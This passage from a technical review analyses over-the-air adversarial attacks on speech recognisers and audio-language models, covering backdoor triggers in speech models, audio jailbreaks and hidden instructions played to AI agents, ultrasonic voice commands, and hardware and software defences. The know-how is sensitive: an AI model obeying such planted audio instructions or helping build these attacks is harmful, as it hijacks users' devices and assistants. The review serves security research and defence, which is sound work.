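The attack added half as much error on pair B as on pair A. Pair B looks more vulnerable when judged only by its error under attack, because the recogniser was already getting 30% of words wrong through it without the attack.

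The last column allows for the fact that a poor device leaves the attacker fewer correct words to spoil. It divides the added error by the share of words that were right before the attack:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{benign}}}{1 - \text{WER}_{\text{benign}}}$$

Both measures rank pair A first here, but they can disagree. If an attack raised the error rate on a third pair from 60% to 80%, it would add 20 points, the same as on pair B, but it would affect half of the words that had been right, a larger share than on pair A. Reporting the benign and attacked rates separately lets readers calculate either measure.

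Both calculations become unreliable when a recogniser inserts many extra words. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times, and *Too Good to Be True* (2026) found that this lowered its word accuracy to −2061% on some noisy recordings, a word error rate above 2,000%. A few such transcripts can dominate the average for a noisy phone. Medians, or separate counts of substituted, deleted and inserted words, would reveal the problem.

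### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The benign control matters most for untargeted attacks, because any error counts in the attacker's favour, including errors that the microphone would have caused anyway. The distortion is worst when a study counts a sentence as a success if its transcript contains at least one mistake. If word errors are independent, the chance of that in a sentence of $n$ words is

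$$1 - (1 - \text{WER})^n$$

With the invented benign rates above and ten-word sentences, an attack that did nothing would still count as successful on 40% of sentences for pair A and 97% for pair B.

A targeted attack has the opposite problem, because a device that garbles ordinary commands is likely to garble the attacker's phrase too. At the same invented error rates, a five-word command spoken normally would come through intact 77% of the time on pair A and 17% of the time on pair B. If a hidden version of the command succeeded 40% of the time on A and 10% on B, it would reach 52% of the normal rate on A and 60% on B. The attack would therefore do about as well on both pairs relative to the ordinary command, although the raw success rates make B look four times as safe.

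Attacks and ordinary speech do not always suffer together, which is why a benign result cannot stand in for an attack test. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* provides a digital example, in which the researchers removed high frequencies from the files before giving them to a small version of Whisper. The table gives word error rates:

| Input to the recogniser | Unfiltered | High frequencies removed | Added error, unfiltered | Added error, filtered |
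|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 4.75% | 6.45% | – | – |
| Projected gradient descent attack | 61.06% | 16.28% | 56.3 points | 9.8 points |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 68.39% | 70.7 points | 61.9 points |

The filter worsened performance on ordinary speech by less than two points but removed most of the effect of the conventional perturbation. It barely weakened the feature-vocoder attack. A microphone that picks up little treble might have a similar effect. It would then block the conventional attack but not the feature-vocoder attack, and would seem normal in everyday use.

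An unfamiliar microphone can make a speaker verification system reject more genuine speakers, lower a backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary speech, and cause more false alarms in an attack detector, so all three need the same check.

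## Backdoor triggers and audio-language model attacks played to consumer devices

All the attacks described so far target a model trained on data that the attacker has not tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger sound to some of the training recordings and relabels them with a chosen output. The trained model handles ordinary speech normally but produces the chosen output when the trigger is present. Because the attacker picks the trigger before the model is trained, they can choose a sound that loudspeakers play and microphones record well, whereas a perturbation has to suit a model that is already trained.

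### What filtering does to different triggers

Let $h$ be the combined impulse response of loudspeaker, room and microphone, $x$ the speech and $c$ a trigger mixed into it. The microphone then records

$$h * (x + c) = h * x + h * c$$

so the trigger arrives as a filtered version of itself. If $c$ is a steady tone of frequency $f_0$, filtering can change only its strength and timing:

$$h * \sin(2\pi f_0 t) = A \sin(2\pi f_0 t + \varphi)$$

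The result depends on $A$, which is how strongly the devices and room pass that one frequency. Android's recommendations are much looser above 4 kHz than below it, so a low tone should reach the model through almost any phone, while a high one may be lost on some. Noise suppression could also remove a steady tone, because it resembles constant background noise.

A natural sound, such as a siren or a dog's bark, covers many frequencies and changes over time. A dip in a phone's frequency response weakens only part of it, so the model may still recognise the rest, much as it recognises speech through a mediocre microphone.

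A room-echo trigger adds no separate sound. The attacker convolves speech with the impulse response $r$ of a particular room, and the model learns to give the chosen output for speech with that echo. After playback the recording is

$$h * (r * x) = (h * r) * x$$

The devices' filtering and the trigger's echo combine into one filter. A phone's impulse response is short compared with a room's, so the phone can colour the echo but cannot remove its long tail. The room where the attacker plays the recording probably disrupts the trigger more than the phone does, because it adds a second tail.

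### Three triggers on three phones

In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) played all three types of trigger to phones. The paper is mainly about a method for detecting backdoored inputs, and the playback test is a small part of it. They trained one model to identify which of 251 people was speaking and another to recognise spoken commands. They inserted the triggers before the usual augmentation, in which software varies the training recordings, so the models probably learned from altered versions of each trigger too.

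For each trigger and task, ten recordings were played through one loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded on an Honor Magic4 Pro, an iPhone 12 and an LG Wing. This produced 30 new recordings per trigger and task, and 180 in all. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The rates for files appear to come from the speaker recognition model.

| Trigger | Success with the file | Played, speaker recognition | Played, speech commands |
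|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 99.2% | 30/30 | 27/30 (90%) |
| Natural sound | 100% | 30/30 | 30/30 (100%) |
| Room echo | 97.9% | 30/30 | 28/30 (93.3%) |

*STEP* attributes the losses on speech commands to playback weakening the triggers' high frequencies. But the same equipment caused no losses in speaker recognition, so the explanation must also involve the command model, which may have needed a stronger trigger. Chance could also explain some of the losses. If the echo trigger's true success rate on commands was 97.9%, as with files, the chance of two or more failures in 30 independent trials would be 13%. For the tone, with a true rate of 99.2%, the chance of three or more failures would be only 0.2%, so playback probably did make it less effective.

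The averages do not show that any phone was better than another. For the tone, 27 successes in 30 recordings could mean one failure on each phone or three on one phone. Even three failures on one phone would be weak evidence that it was worse, because three randomly distributed failures would all fall on the same phone 9% of the time. A phone that succeeded ten times out of ten could also have a true success rate as low as 72%.

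The echo trigger still worked in 58 of 60 recordings, even though the meeting room added its own echo to the artificial one already in the played speech. *STEP* describes this type of trigger as one that stops working when the acoustic environment changes, and half of its detector relies on that fragility. That half applies 11 digital alterations, including added noise, different room echoes and low-pass filtering, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Used alone, it gave a randomly chosen echo-triggered input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one 94% of the time. Real playback evidently disrupted the trigger less than at least some of those alterations did, perhaps because the phones were close to the loudspeaker.

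The published results do not include a benign control, which would be especially useful for the echo trigger. A meeting room adds echo to all speech, so a backdoored model might give the attacker's output for ordinary speech there too. A success rate measured only on triggered recordings would include any cases where the room's echo, rather than the trigger, caused the output.

### A siren through one loudspeaker or two

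*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) reports a more thorough playback test that includes that control. The attack targets acoustic foundation models, which are general-purpose speech networks that developers adapt to tasks such as transcription or speaker verification. The attacker publishes a tampered copy of such a network without knowing what task it will be used for, and so cannot choose a specific output. Instead, the trigger makes the network replace its internal representation of the speech with one that carries almost no information, so any task that depends on it fails.

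Yun and colleagues tested a one-second siren on a speech recogniser. They played 204 recordings through an iPad Pro M2 to a MacBook Pro one metre away, first with speech and siren mixed in one file. In a second arrangement, one loudspeaker played the speech and another, on the opposite side of the microphone, played the siren. This is closer to a real attack, in which a person talks and the attacker controls only the trigger. It also separates the paths, since the speech and the siren each pass through a different loudspeaker:

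$$y = h_{\text{mic}} * (h_1 * x + h_2 * c) + n$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ each include a loudspeaker and its path through the room. The table gives word error rates, with the differences added:

| Input | Untampered model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, as a file | 11.22% | 11.46% | 0.2 points |
| Speech, played | 15.30% | 16.56% | 1.3 points |
| Speech and siren, as a file | 13.77% | 99.88% | 86.1 points |
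| Speech and siren, one loudspeaker | 25.11% | 80.71% | 55.6 points |
| Speech and siren, two loudspeakers | 24.84% | 82.74% | 57.9 points |

Playback raised the backdoored model's error on ordinary speech by about five points, so neither the devices nor the tampering can explain error rates above 80%. The untampered model is an even better control. Its error reached 25% when the siren played, so the siren itself made the speech harder to transcribe. The backdoor accounts for the remaining 56 to 58 points. It accounted for 86 points when the audio was supplied as files, so playback reduced the backdoor's effect by about a third.

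The siren may have interfered more over the air because it was louder relative to the speech. In the digital test it was 10 dB weaker than the speech, but for the playback test Yun and colleagues adjusted both to comparable loudness. They played the audio at about 80 dB, which is louder than ordinary conversation and put the trigger well above the room's 60 dB background noise.

Playing the speech and siren through separate loudspeakers made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the attack does not require a single loudspeaker to play a prepared mixture. It is weaker evidence about loudspeaker quality, because Yun and colleagues name only the iPad and test no other combination.

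Another trigger in the same paper, a beep followed by a bark, might depend more on the devices. The model learned to respond only to the two sounds in that order. In tests with audio files, the backdoored model's error was 81.9% for the full sequence, but only 14.9% for the bark alone and 11.9% for the beep. If a phone's noise suppression removed the beep, the bark would probably have no effect. Yun and colleagues did not play this trigger over the air.

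### Replacing one word

The attack in *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) changes a single word, whereas the siren spoils the whole transcript. The trigger is a burst of noise about 0.4 seconds long. When the burst coincides with a spoken word, the recogniser replaces that word with the attacker's, for example writing "allowed" instead of "denied". Different bursts produce different words.

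Nafez and colleagues limited the noise to between 300 and 3,400 Hz to match speech. This should also make the trigger less sensitive to the choice of phone, because Android's recommendation is strictest in that range. A bigger risk is that the trigger will be too faint. In the attack files, the noise is at least 22 dB below the speech it overlaps, so if speech reached the microphone at 65 dB, the trigger would arrive at 43 dB or less. That could be enough in a quiet office, but background noise might well mask it in the examination rooms that Awan and colleagues measured at 55 to 59 dB.

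Nafez and colleagues played 50 English sentences to a microphone 1.5 m away in a small office:

| Recogniser | Success with files | Success when played | Word error without trigger, files | Word error without trigger, played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 82.7% | 82.5% | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Whisper Medium | 93.2% | 89.2% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The paper describes the hardware only as a standard loudspeaker and microphone. Success fell by 0.2 and 4 points after playback, but the digital rates come from a different and larger set of sentences, so these drops don't cleanly measure the effect of playback. The error on ordinary speech also suggests that the sets differ, because it was slightly lower after playback, whereas playback raised it by four points in the siren test and far more with DeepSpeech. The 50 sentences may have been easier, or the recording conditions unusually good. Running the same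 sentences as files would have distinguished between these explanations.

The number of trials is also unclear. One yes-or-no result from each of 50 sentences would give an even whole-number percentage, which neither 82.5% nor 89.2% is. Some sentences may have contained several triggers. With 50 independent trials, the confidence interval around 89.2% would run from 78% to 95%, which includes the digital result.

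The test avoided the hardest practical problem, timing. Nafez and colleagues knew when each word would occur and played the noise at that moment. They acknowledge that an attacker listening to spontaneous speech could only guess when to play it. Their results therefore show how well a correctly timed trigger survives, and a real attacker's success rate through the same devices could be much lower.

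### Sounds that redirect an audio-language model

Audio-language models can answer questions and follow instructions, so an attacker can aim for more than a wrong transcript. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of attacker in *AudioJailbreak*. One controls the whole input and wants the model to comply with a harmful request. The other waits until a user has finished speaking to the model, then plays a short sound that makes it give a reply the attacker has chosen. Both compute their sounds with full access to the model.

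The researchers played the attacks through a Xiaodu X9 Pro smart speaker in a 10 by 4 m room, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside. They recorded everything on an iPhone 15 Plus. In tests of the second attacker, a TMall Intang 6 smart speaker stood in for the user. They tested each prompt ten times and reported both the share of successful trials and the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

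The first attacker succeeded at least once on 88% of prompts against one model, Qwen-Audio, from 2 m. For the second attacker, *AudioJailbreak* gives results for eight models, with the two smart speakers on opposite sides of the phone (the averages are added here):

| Distance | Successful trials, range | Average | Prompts with at least one success, range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 66–84% | 78% | 94–100% | 99% |
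| 2 m | 40–68% | 60% | 40–92% | 81% |
| 3 m | 22–44% | 37% | 30–70% | 60% |

At 3 m, about 40% of prompts failed in all ten trials. If every trial had an independent 37% chance of success, only 1% of prompts would fail all ten. The outcome must therefore depend heavily on the prompt or its recording.

The drop in success with distance is suspiciously similar across models. For six of the eight, the success rate fell by exactly 16 percentage points between 1 and 2 m and by exactly 24 points between 2 and 3 m. Separate measurements would normally vary more than this by chance, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern. The averages are best treated as rough until another group repeats the test.

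The positions of the smart speakers affected the attack's success even when the devices and distance stayed the same. When the two speakers were 1 m from the phone on opposite sides, the second attacker succeeded at least once on every prompt against Qwen-Audio. When they were on the same side, 60 degrees apart as seen from the phone, it succeeded at least once on 70% of prompts. A researcher who swapped phones without controlling the angle could easily mistake such a 30-point difference for an effect of the microphone.

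The comparison with earlier attacks fits the idea that playback harms finely tuned sounds more than speech. VoiceJailbreak, which uses an ordinary spoken story to persuade a model to comply, succeeded about as often over the air as digitally. Another attack, which adds an optimised perturbation, never succeeded over the air. The second attacker's sound also failed every time unless the optimisation included simulated room echoes, even with no limit on the perturbation's loudness. The choice of loudspeaker or microphone should therefore matter less for an attack in plain speech, but tests with one smart speaker and one iPhone are too few to show how much less.

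### Instructions played while the user is talking

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) overlaid a hidden instruction on the user's speech rather than playing it after a question, when the user might notice a strange sound. Their targets were agents, audio models that can operate apps and other tools. The attacker has no access to the model and disguises the instruction in one of ten ways, such as translating it into a foreign language, speeding it up or making it resemble noise.

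The main test was digital and covered 11 models in a simulated environment. Attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's low figure is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because it carried out only 42% of ordinary instructions when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that often misunderstands its user will often miss an attacker's instructions too, and a bad microphone can similarly make an attack look weak.

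The disguise affected the success rate more than the model did. Foreign-language instructions succeeded 72% of the time and whispered ones 6%. Ultrasonic commands had the highest digital success rate, at 82%, but this is poor evidence of how they would perform on any phone, because they depend on the microphone's non-linearity and a file fed directly to a model never passes through a microphone.

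Liu and colleagues then varied distance (up to 5 m), angle and the overlap between the two instructions in physical tests. Success generally fell with distance. Inaudible attacks weakened more noticeably, while audible but confusing ones, such as foreign speech, held up comparatively well. This would be expected if a wide range of hardware can carry ordinary speech frequencies but ultrasound depends on particular components. The group also tried selected attacks, with human volunteers, on a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, so that test included the phone's own processing. They describe the physical results as case evidence for the devices and settings they tested.

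### How much one phone or three can establish

The four experiments with recorded playback used few devices for the attack sound:

| Attack | Loudspeaker | Recording device | Device pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, natural sound and room echo | One, unnamed | Honor Magic4 Pro, iPhone 12, LG Wing | 3 |
| Siren | iPad Pro M2, plus a second loudspeaker in one test | MacBook Pro | 1 or 2 |
| One-word replacement | One, unnamed | One, unnamed | 1 |
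| Sound after the user's speech | Xiaodu X9 Pro | iPhone 15 Plus | 1 |

A test with one loudspeaker and microphone pair is enough to show that an attack works over the air, not just as a file. All four attacks worked over the air with consumer hardware in ordinary rooms. Estimating how often an attack would work across the phones people own requires testing many phones, because each phone counts as one observation no matter how many recordings it makes.

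The trigger worked on all three phones tested, but at the 95% confidence level that result is compatible with as many as 63% of phones blocking it. If 20% of phones blocked it, three phones chosen at random would still all let it through 51% of the time. Bringing the upper limit below 10% would take 29 phones, all of them successes. These figures assume the phones were chosen at random, but all three were expensive models when new. In Metamorph, the cheapest phone was the one that resisted the attack.

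More recordings cannot make up for a lack of phones. If researchers test $D$ phones with $n$ independent recordings on each, the standard error of the average success rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{D} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Dn}}$$

where $p$ is the average success rate and $\sigma$ measures how much the true rate varies from phone to phone. The success rates of Metamorph's stronger version on its four phones had a standard deviation of 17.5 points. Taking that as a rough value for $\sigma$ and 90% for $p$ gives:

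| Design | Total recordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 phone, 10 recordings | 10 | 19.9 points |
| 1 phone, 1,000 recordings | 1,000 | 17.5 points |
| 3 phones, 10 recordings each | 30 | 11.5 points |
| 10 phones, 10 recordings each | 100 | 6.3 points |

Increasing the number of recordings on one phone from ten to 1,000 hardly improves the estimate, but 100 recordings split evenly across ten phones give a much better one. The true variation between phones may be smaller for a siren than for Metamorph's perturbations, since a natural sound should tolerate filtering better. But a test on one phone cannot estimate $\sigma$, and with three phones its 95% interval runs from about half to more than six times the observed value, assuming that success rates vary roughly normally.

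## Ultrasonic commands and the microphone's non-linearity

In the attacks described so far, the hardware could only weaken a sound that already deceived the model when given to it directly as a file. An ultrasonic command is inaudible to people and contains no energy at the frequencies of speech, so it relies on a slight distortion in the microphone to turn it into a spoken command.

### How a squared term produces speech

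An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound pressure $s$. A real microphone also responds weakly to the square of the pressure:

$$y = a\,s + b\,s^2$$

Suppose the sound is a tone of frequency $f_c$, too high to hear, whose strength follows a voice signal $m(t)$:

$$s(t) = P\,[1 + m(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

Since $\cos^2 x = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2x)$, the squared term becomes

$$b\,s^2 = \frac{bP^2}{2}\,\big[1 + 2m(t) + m(t)^2\big]\big[1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)\big]$$

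Multiplying out the brackets gives the term $bP^2\,m(t)$, a copy of the voice signal at its normal, audible frequencies. The $m^2$ term distorts the copy somewhat, and the terms near $2f_c$ are ultrasonic.

Phones have a low-pass filter that removes ultrasound before the analog-to-digital converter samples the signal. But the filter comes after the non-linear stage that creates a copy of the command at speech frequencies, so the copy passes through. A filter placed before that stage would stop the attack.

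If the microphone's relative sensitivity at the frequency $f_c$ is $H$, the copy's strength is $bH^2P^2$. A microphone that is 6 dB less sensitive to ultrasound therefore produces a copy 12 dB weaker. Doubling the distance also weakens the copy by 12 dB, but it weakens ordinary speech by only 6 dB.

Both $b$ and $H$ vary between microphones, and datasheets for speech microphones mostly cover audible frequencies. *Non-intrusive MEMS microphone sensing of acoustic field state in resonant acoustic levitators* (2026), a study unrelated to attacks, compared two MEMS models and found that one had a higher overload point at the ultrasonic frequency tested. Electrical tape over the inlet strongly weakened the signal, and plaster tape made individual microphones differ more from one another.

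### Sixteen devices and one ultrasonic loudspeaker

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested ultrasonic commands on 16 models of voice-controlled device, including phones, computers and smart speakers. They played the commands through an ultrasonic loudspeaker in a laboratory with about 55 dB of background noise. For each device, they looked for the frequency that gave the strongest copy of the command and the greatest distance at which the attack worked. A command counted only if the assistant transcribed every word correctly.

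| Device | Best frequency | Greatest distance, command | Greatest distance, wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 27.9 kHz | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 24 kHz | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 22.3 kHz | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 28.4 kHz | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone SE, first unit | 22.6 kHz | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| iPhone SE, second unit | 22.4 kHz | 21 cm | 24 cm |
| Nexus 5X | 30.7 kHz | 6 cm | 11 cm |
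| iPhone 6s | 26 kHz | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 24 kHz | never | 2 cm |

All the iPhones ran Siri and received the same command, but among those that accepted it, the maximum distance at which it worked ranged from 4 to 175 cm. If the sound level falls by 6 dB per doubling of distance, the iPhone 6s needed ultrasound about 33 dB stronger than the iPhone 4s did. The two iPhone SEs differed by only about 3 dB, roughly the variation between microphone capsules of one product line. This suggests that the model matters much more than the individual unit, though the evidence is a single pair of phones.

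The iPhone 4s accepted commands at frequencies from 20 to 42 kHz, while the Nexus 5X and iPhone 6s each responded at only one frequency. Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in the microphones' frequency response and in the circuits that follow them.

The squared term alone cannot explain all the measurements. For a voice signal that is a single pure tone, the formula predicts a second harmonic a quarter as strong as the tone. On a Nexus 7 tablet, both the second and third harmonics were stronger than the tone when the ultrasound was below 23 kHz. Higher powers of $s$ or other circuits must have contributed, and the resulting distortion made the commands unintelligible to the recogniser at those frequencies.

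The recogniser also affects the distance. On the same iPhone SE, commands worked from 30 cm with Siri but only 16 cm with voice search in Chrome. A ThinkPad laptop accepted a command from 58 cm but its wake word from only 8 cm.

The distances in the table are useful mainly for comparing devices tested with the same loudspeaker and command. None of them is a distance beyond which a device is safe. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a separate test of the same principle, reports 100% success against an Android phone at 3 m and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 m. Stronger ultrasonic equipment later extended the range to almost 12 m.

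### Ordinary loudspeakers and their upper limit

A special loudspeaker can produce almost any ultrasonic frequency, but ordinary ones do so less reliably. When Zhang and colleagues played a command from a Galaxy S6 Edge to an Apple Watch at a distance of 2 cm, it worked every time at 21 and 23 kHz and never at 22 or 24 kHz.

Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, designed the NUIT attack for the loudspeakers in everyday devices. Playback at 44,100 samples per second cannot reproduce sounds above about 22 kHz, and most adults hear little above 16 kHz. The whole command must therefore fit into the 6 kHz between those limits, where small loudspeakers are already getting weaker. Some young people can hear sounds in this range.

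Xia and colleagues paired 13 playback devices with 11 receiving devices and recorded the greatest distance at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded. This is a selection of their results:

| Played through | To iPhone XR | To Pixel 3 | To LG V35 | To Echo Dot | To Dell laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 cm | 4 cm | 50 cm | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| iMac | 13 cm | 13 cm | 390 cm | 50 cm | 370 cm |
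| Samsung TV | 35 cm | 120 cm | 460 cm | 350 cm | 150 cm |
| Dell laptop | failed | 25 cm | 300 cm | 90 cm | 50 cm |
| LG V35 | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The LG V35's loudspeaker responds too poorly above 16 kHz to play this attack, but its microphone picked up the attack from farther away than any other phone's. The Pixel 3 uses the same assistant, so the large difference in distance between the two phones probably comes from their hardware.

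Xia and colleagues explain the distances mainly by the power of the loudspeaker, which fits the contrast between phones and a television. But tests with two car audio systems show that power is not the only factor. Attacks from a Ford and a Nissan reached Android phones and smart speakers from similar distances. The Ford also reached the three devices running Siri, from about 30 cm, while the Nissan never did. Siri's wake word needs frequencies up to 6 kHz, and the other assistants' wake words only up to 4 kHz, so the Nissan's loudspeakers may lose the upper part of the band. In a related test, mp3 files, which discard high frequencies, also failed against Siri but worked against the other assistants.

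The effects of loudspeaker and receiving device are not additive here, as they nearly were in the speaker verification experiment. The Samsung TV had a longer range than the iMac with nine of the 11 receiving devices, but the iMac reached the two Windows laptops from more than twice as far as the TV. Xia and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The loudspeakers may be strong at different frequencies, or some condition may have changed between tests.

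Near-ultrasound still works on newer devices. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) used it to send harmful requests to the chatbot Grok-4 through a HiVi loudspeaker and three recording devices. The non-refusal score, judged by another model, was 0.78 through both a Hikvision microphone and an iPhone 14 Pro, and 0.68 through a Redmi Note 12. With 50 requests, the gap is about five answers, which could be due to chance. The score also depends on how often Grok-4 refuses harmful requests, so a word error rate for each device would have measured the hardware better.

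Ultrasound can also reach a phone through the surface it lies on. *SUAD* (2025) tested such an attack on six smartphones and reports that it activated the assistant more than 89.8% of the time.

### The phone that resisted

The iPhone 6 Plus, which Zhang and colleagues could activate only from 2 cm, also withstood NUIT. Xia and colleagues attribute this to an amplifier with low gain. When they played an 18 kHz tone at increasing levels, the iPhone X's recorded output stopped rising in proportion to the input at 73 dB, while the iPhone 6 Plus's remained proportional up to 115 dB. Their attack reaches the microphone at 75 to 80 dB, which is enough to distort the signal in the iPhone X but not in the iPhone 6 Plus.

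Low gain would weaken the attack more than it weakens speech. If an amplifier has gain $g$ and its distortion depends on its output, then

$$y = g\,s + c\,(g\,s)^2$$

Reducing the gain by 10 dB lowers ordinary speech by 10 dB and the unwanted copy by 20 dB.

The measurement does not prove that the amplifier is responsible. A microphone that is less sensitive at 18 kHz would give a similar curve. Automatic gain control could also have flattened the iPhone X's output, since Xia and colleagues measured recorded files rather than the amplifier. Repeating the test with a 1 kHz tone would show whether the gain is also low for speech.

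A test with ordinary commands suggests that it is. Xia and colleagues played "Hey Siri, turn down the volume" at 40 dB to imitate a soft voice:

| Distance | iPhone 6 Plus activated | iPhone 6 Plus carried out the command | iPhone X and XR, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 30 cm | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 cm | 10% | 0% | 100% |

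They conclude that a low-gain microphone is a poor defence, because legitimate users would have to raise their voices. The table supports this for soft speech. But 40 dB is at least 25 dB below the level that Awan and colleagues take as normal at 30 cm, so a low-gain microphone could be much less of a problem for someone speaking normally. The iPhone 6 Plus is also only one design. A more linear amplifier with normal gain, or a filter in front of the amplifier, could in principle block ultrasonic commands without making speech fainter.

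### Why no single ranking of devices holds

A faint audible perturbation passes through the linear term, $a\,s$. A flat frequency response and low self-noise preserve it, as they preserve speech. An ultrasonic command depends on $b\,s^2$, and neither a flat response below 8 kHz nor low self-noise indicates how large $b$ is. Replacing a phone's microphone with a better one could therefore make the phone easier to attack with audible perturbations and harder to attack with ultrasound.

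Unlike distortion in the microphone, distortion in the loudspeaker hinders the attack. A loudspeaker with a squared term in its response produces the audible copy of the command in the air, where people might hear it, so the attack works best with a loudspeaker that is more linear than the microphone.

A phone can be hard to attack with both audible perturbations and ultrasonic commands. Of the four phones Chen and colleagues tested with audible perturbations, the Nexus 5X was the least vulnerable, and Zhang and colleagues could reach it with ultrasonic commands from no more than 6 cm away. But a phone's resistance to one attack cannot be inferred from its resistance to the other.

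The recogniser further separates the rankings for audible and inaudible attacks. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) reproduced five audible attacks and three inaudible ones on nine fairly recent phones and smart speakers. They list all nine as targets for the inaudible attacks, which included DolphinAttack and NUIT. They list only one to four targets for each audible attack, and none of these are Xiaomi or Huawei devices. An audible perturbation has to suit a particular recogniser, whereas the microphone turns an ultrasonic command into speech that almost any recogniser understands.

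### Blocking ultrasound before it reaches the microphone

Zhang and colleagues proposed two hardware changes but built neither. Manufacturers could use microphones that suppress ultrasound, or add a circuit that detects an ultrasonic command, works out the copy the command will produce, and subtracts that copy.

Ning and colleagues covered an unmodified microphone with a 3D-printed plastic attachment whose small cavities absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz. In simulation, the attachment let through less than 15% of the ultrasound. If that figure refers to amplitude, the audible-frequency copy of the command that the microphone creates would shrink to about 2% of its former strength, because it depends on the square of the ultrasound's amplitude. The attachment blocked every attempt at the three inaudible attacks within their normal working distances.

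The cavities that filter out ultrasonic commands act well above the 8 kHz limit of most recognisers, so they should barely reduce accuracy on benign speech. Audible attacks needed a separate structure, because their frequencies overlap with speech. This structure deliberately makes the response within the speech range uneven, amplifying sound between 2 and 4 kHz by a factor of up to 79 in simulation, to distort the perturbation. At 10 cm, the hardest distance tested, it stopped over 97% of audible attacks.

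With the whole attachment in place, the devices recognised every ordinary command from 20 volunteers and a synthetic voice. But short commands such as "Play music" are easy to recognise, and such strong amplification could still impair dictation or speaker verification. Measuring the word error rate on longer speech would be a better test.

*SUAD* proposes playing ultrasound to disrupt the hidden command instead of blocking it. It reports that this stops more than 98% of inaudible attacks without affecting normal speech.

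### Detecting the command in software

A software update would be cheaper than new hardware. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the copy differs from real speech between 500 and 1000 Hz and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, seven of each kind, but with so few recordings its true accuracy on either kind could be as low as 65%. All the recordings also contained the same phrase, "Hey Siri".

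Xia and colleagues showed that NUIT does not leave the traces on which this and similar detectors rely. Their own detector looks for the ultrasound that produced the copy. It splits a recording into the audible part $s_b$ and the part above 16 kHz, $s_p$, and calculates how closely the first follows the square of the second:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\int s_b(t)\,s_p(t)^2\,dt$$

A high value means the speech probably came from the ultrasound. The detector made no mistakes on 200 attack recordings and 100 ordinary ones, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, which would be a nuisance on a device that people use many times a day.

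All 300 recordings came from an iPhone XR. Xia and colleagues considered the choice of phone unimportant because all microphones are non-linear in the same way. *Sirens' Whisper* contradicts this. Of its three recording devices, only the Redmi Note 12 kept the near-ultrasound in its recordings. The Hikvision microphone and the iPhone 14 Pro filtered it out, so the detector would have nothing to compare with the speech. Yet the attack worked on both, so their filters must act after the copy forms. The detector would have the same problem with true ultrasound on any phone that records at 44,100 samples per second.

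Ning and colleagues likewise warn that detectors tuned to one microphone often fail on another, because microphones differ in sensitivity and frequency response. Outside software also can't access the audio on many smart speakers, so only the manufacturer could install a detector or check how often it rejects a genuine user.

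## Simulating the device pair when the attack is made

An attacker can often choose the loudspeaker, but seldom the phone that will pick up the sound. To account for the unknown phone, the attacker can simulate playback while computing the perturbation, as expectation over transformation does. This helps on a real phone only to the extent that the simulation resembles that phone, and most published simulators model rooms in detail but include very little about devices.

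### Band limits and impulse responses

The crudest model of hardware is a band limit, which keeps the perturbation within the frequencies that most loudspeakers and microphones pass. The Wav2Vec attack described earlier uses the same band limit for every device. Yakura and Sakuma published an attack in 2018 that combined a band limit with recorded impulse responses. A band limit stops the attacker from relying on frequencies that a cheap device would lose, but it treats all devices as identical within the band.

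Room simulators leave out the microphone's frequency response. The one in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) calculates an impulse response only from the room's dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the sound source and microphone. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) explicitly makes the usual assumption that every microphone has a flat frequency response in all directions, on the grounds that this matches the MEMS capsules in common devices. The phones that Awan and colleagues measured did not have flat responses, although a bare capsule may.

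Recorded impulse responses at least include the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone used to record them. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) hides its attacks in music and prepares them with the Aachen database, a public collection of impulse responses recorded with a Genelec studio loudspeaker and Beyerdynamic measurement microphones. The researchers then played the music through a consumer loudspeaker, a Sennheiser SP10, and recorded it with an ATR2100 microphone and an iPhone 12. This is the right kind of test because the simulation did not include those devices, but it covers only two device pairs. Metamorph's discriminator was also meant to make attacks less dependent on the equipment used to record such collections. Impulse responses still leave out clipping, gain control and noise suppression.

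### Generic rooms against the real room

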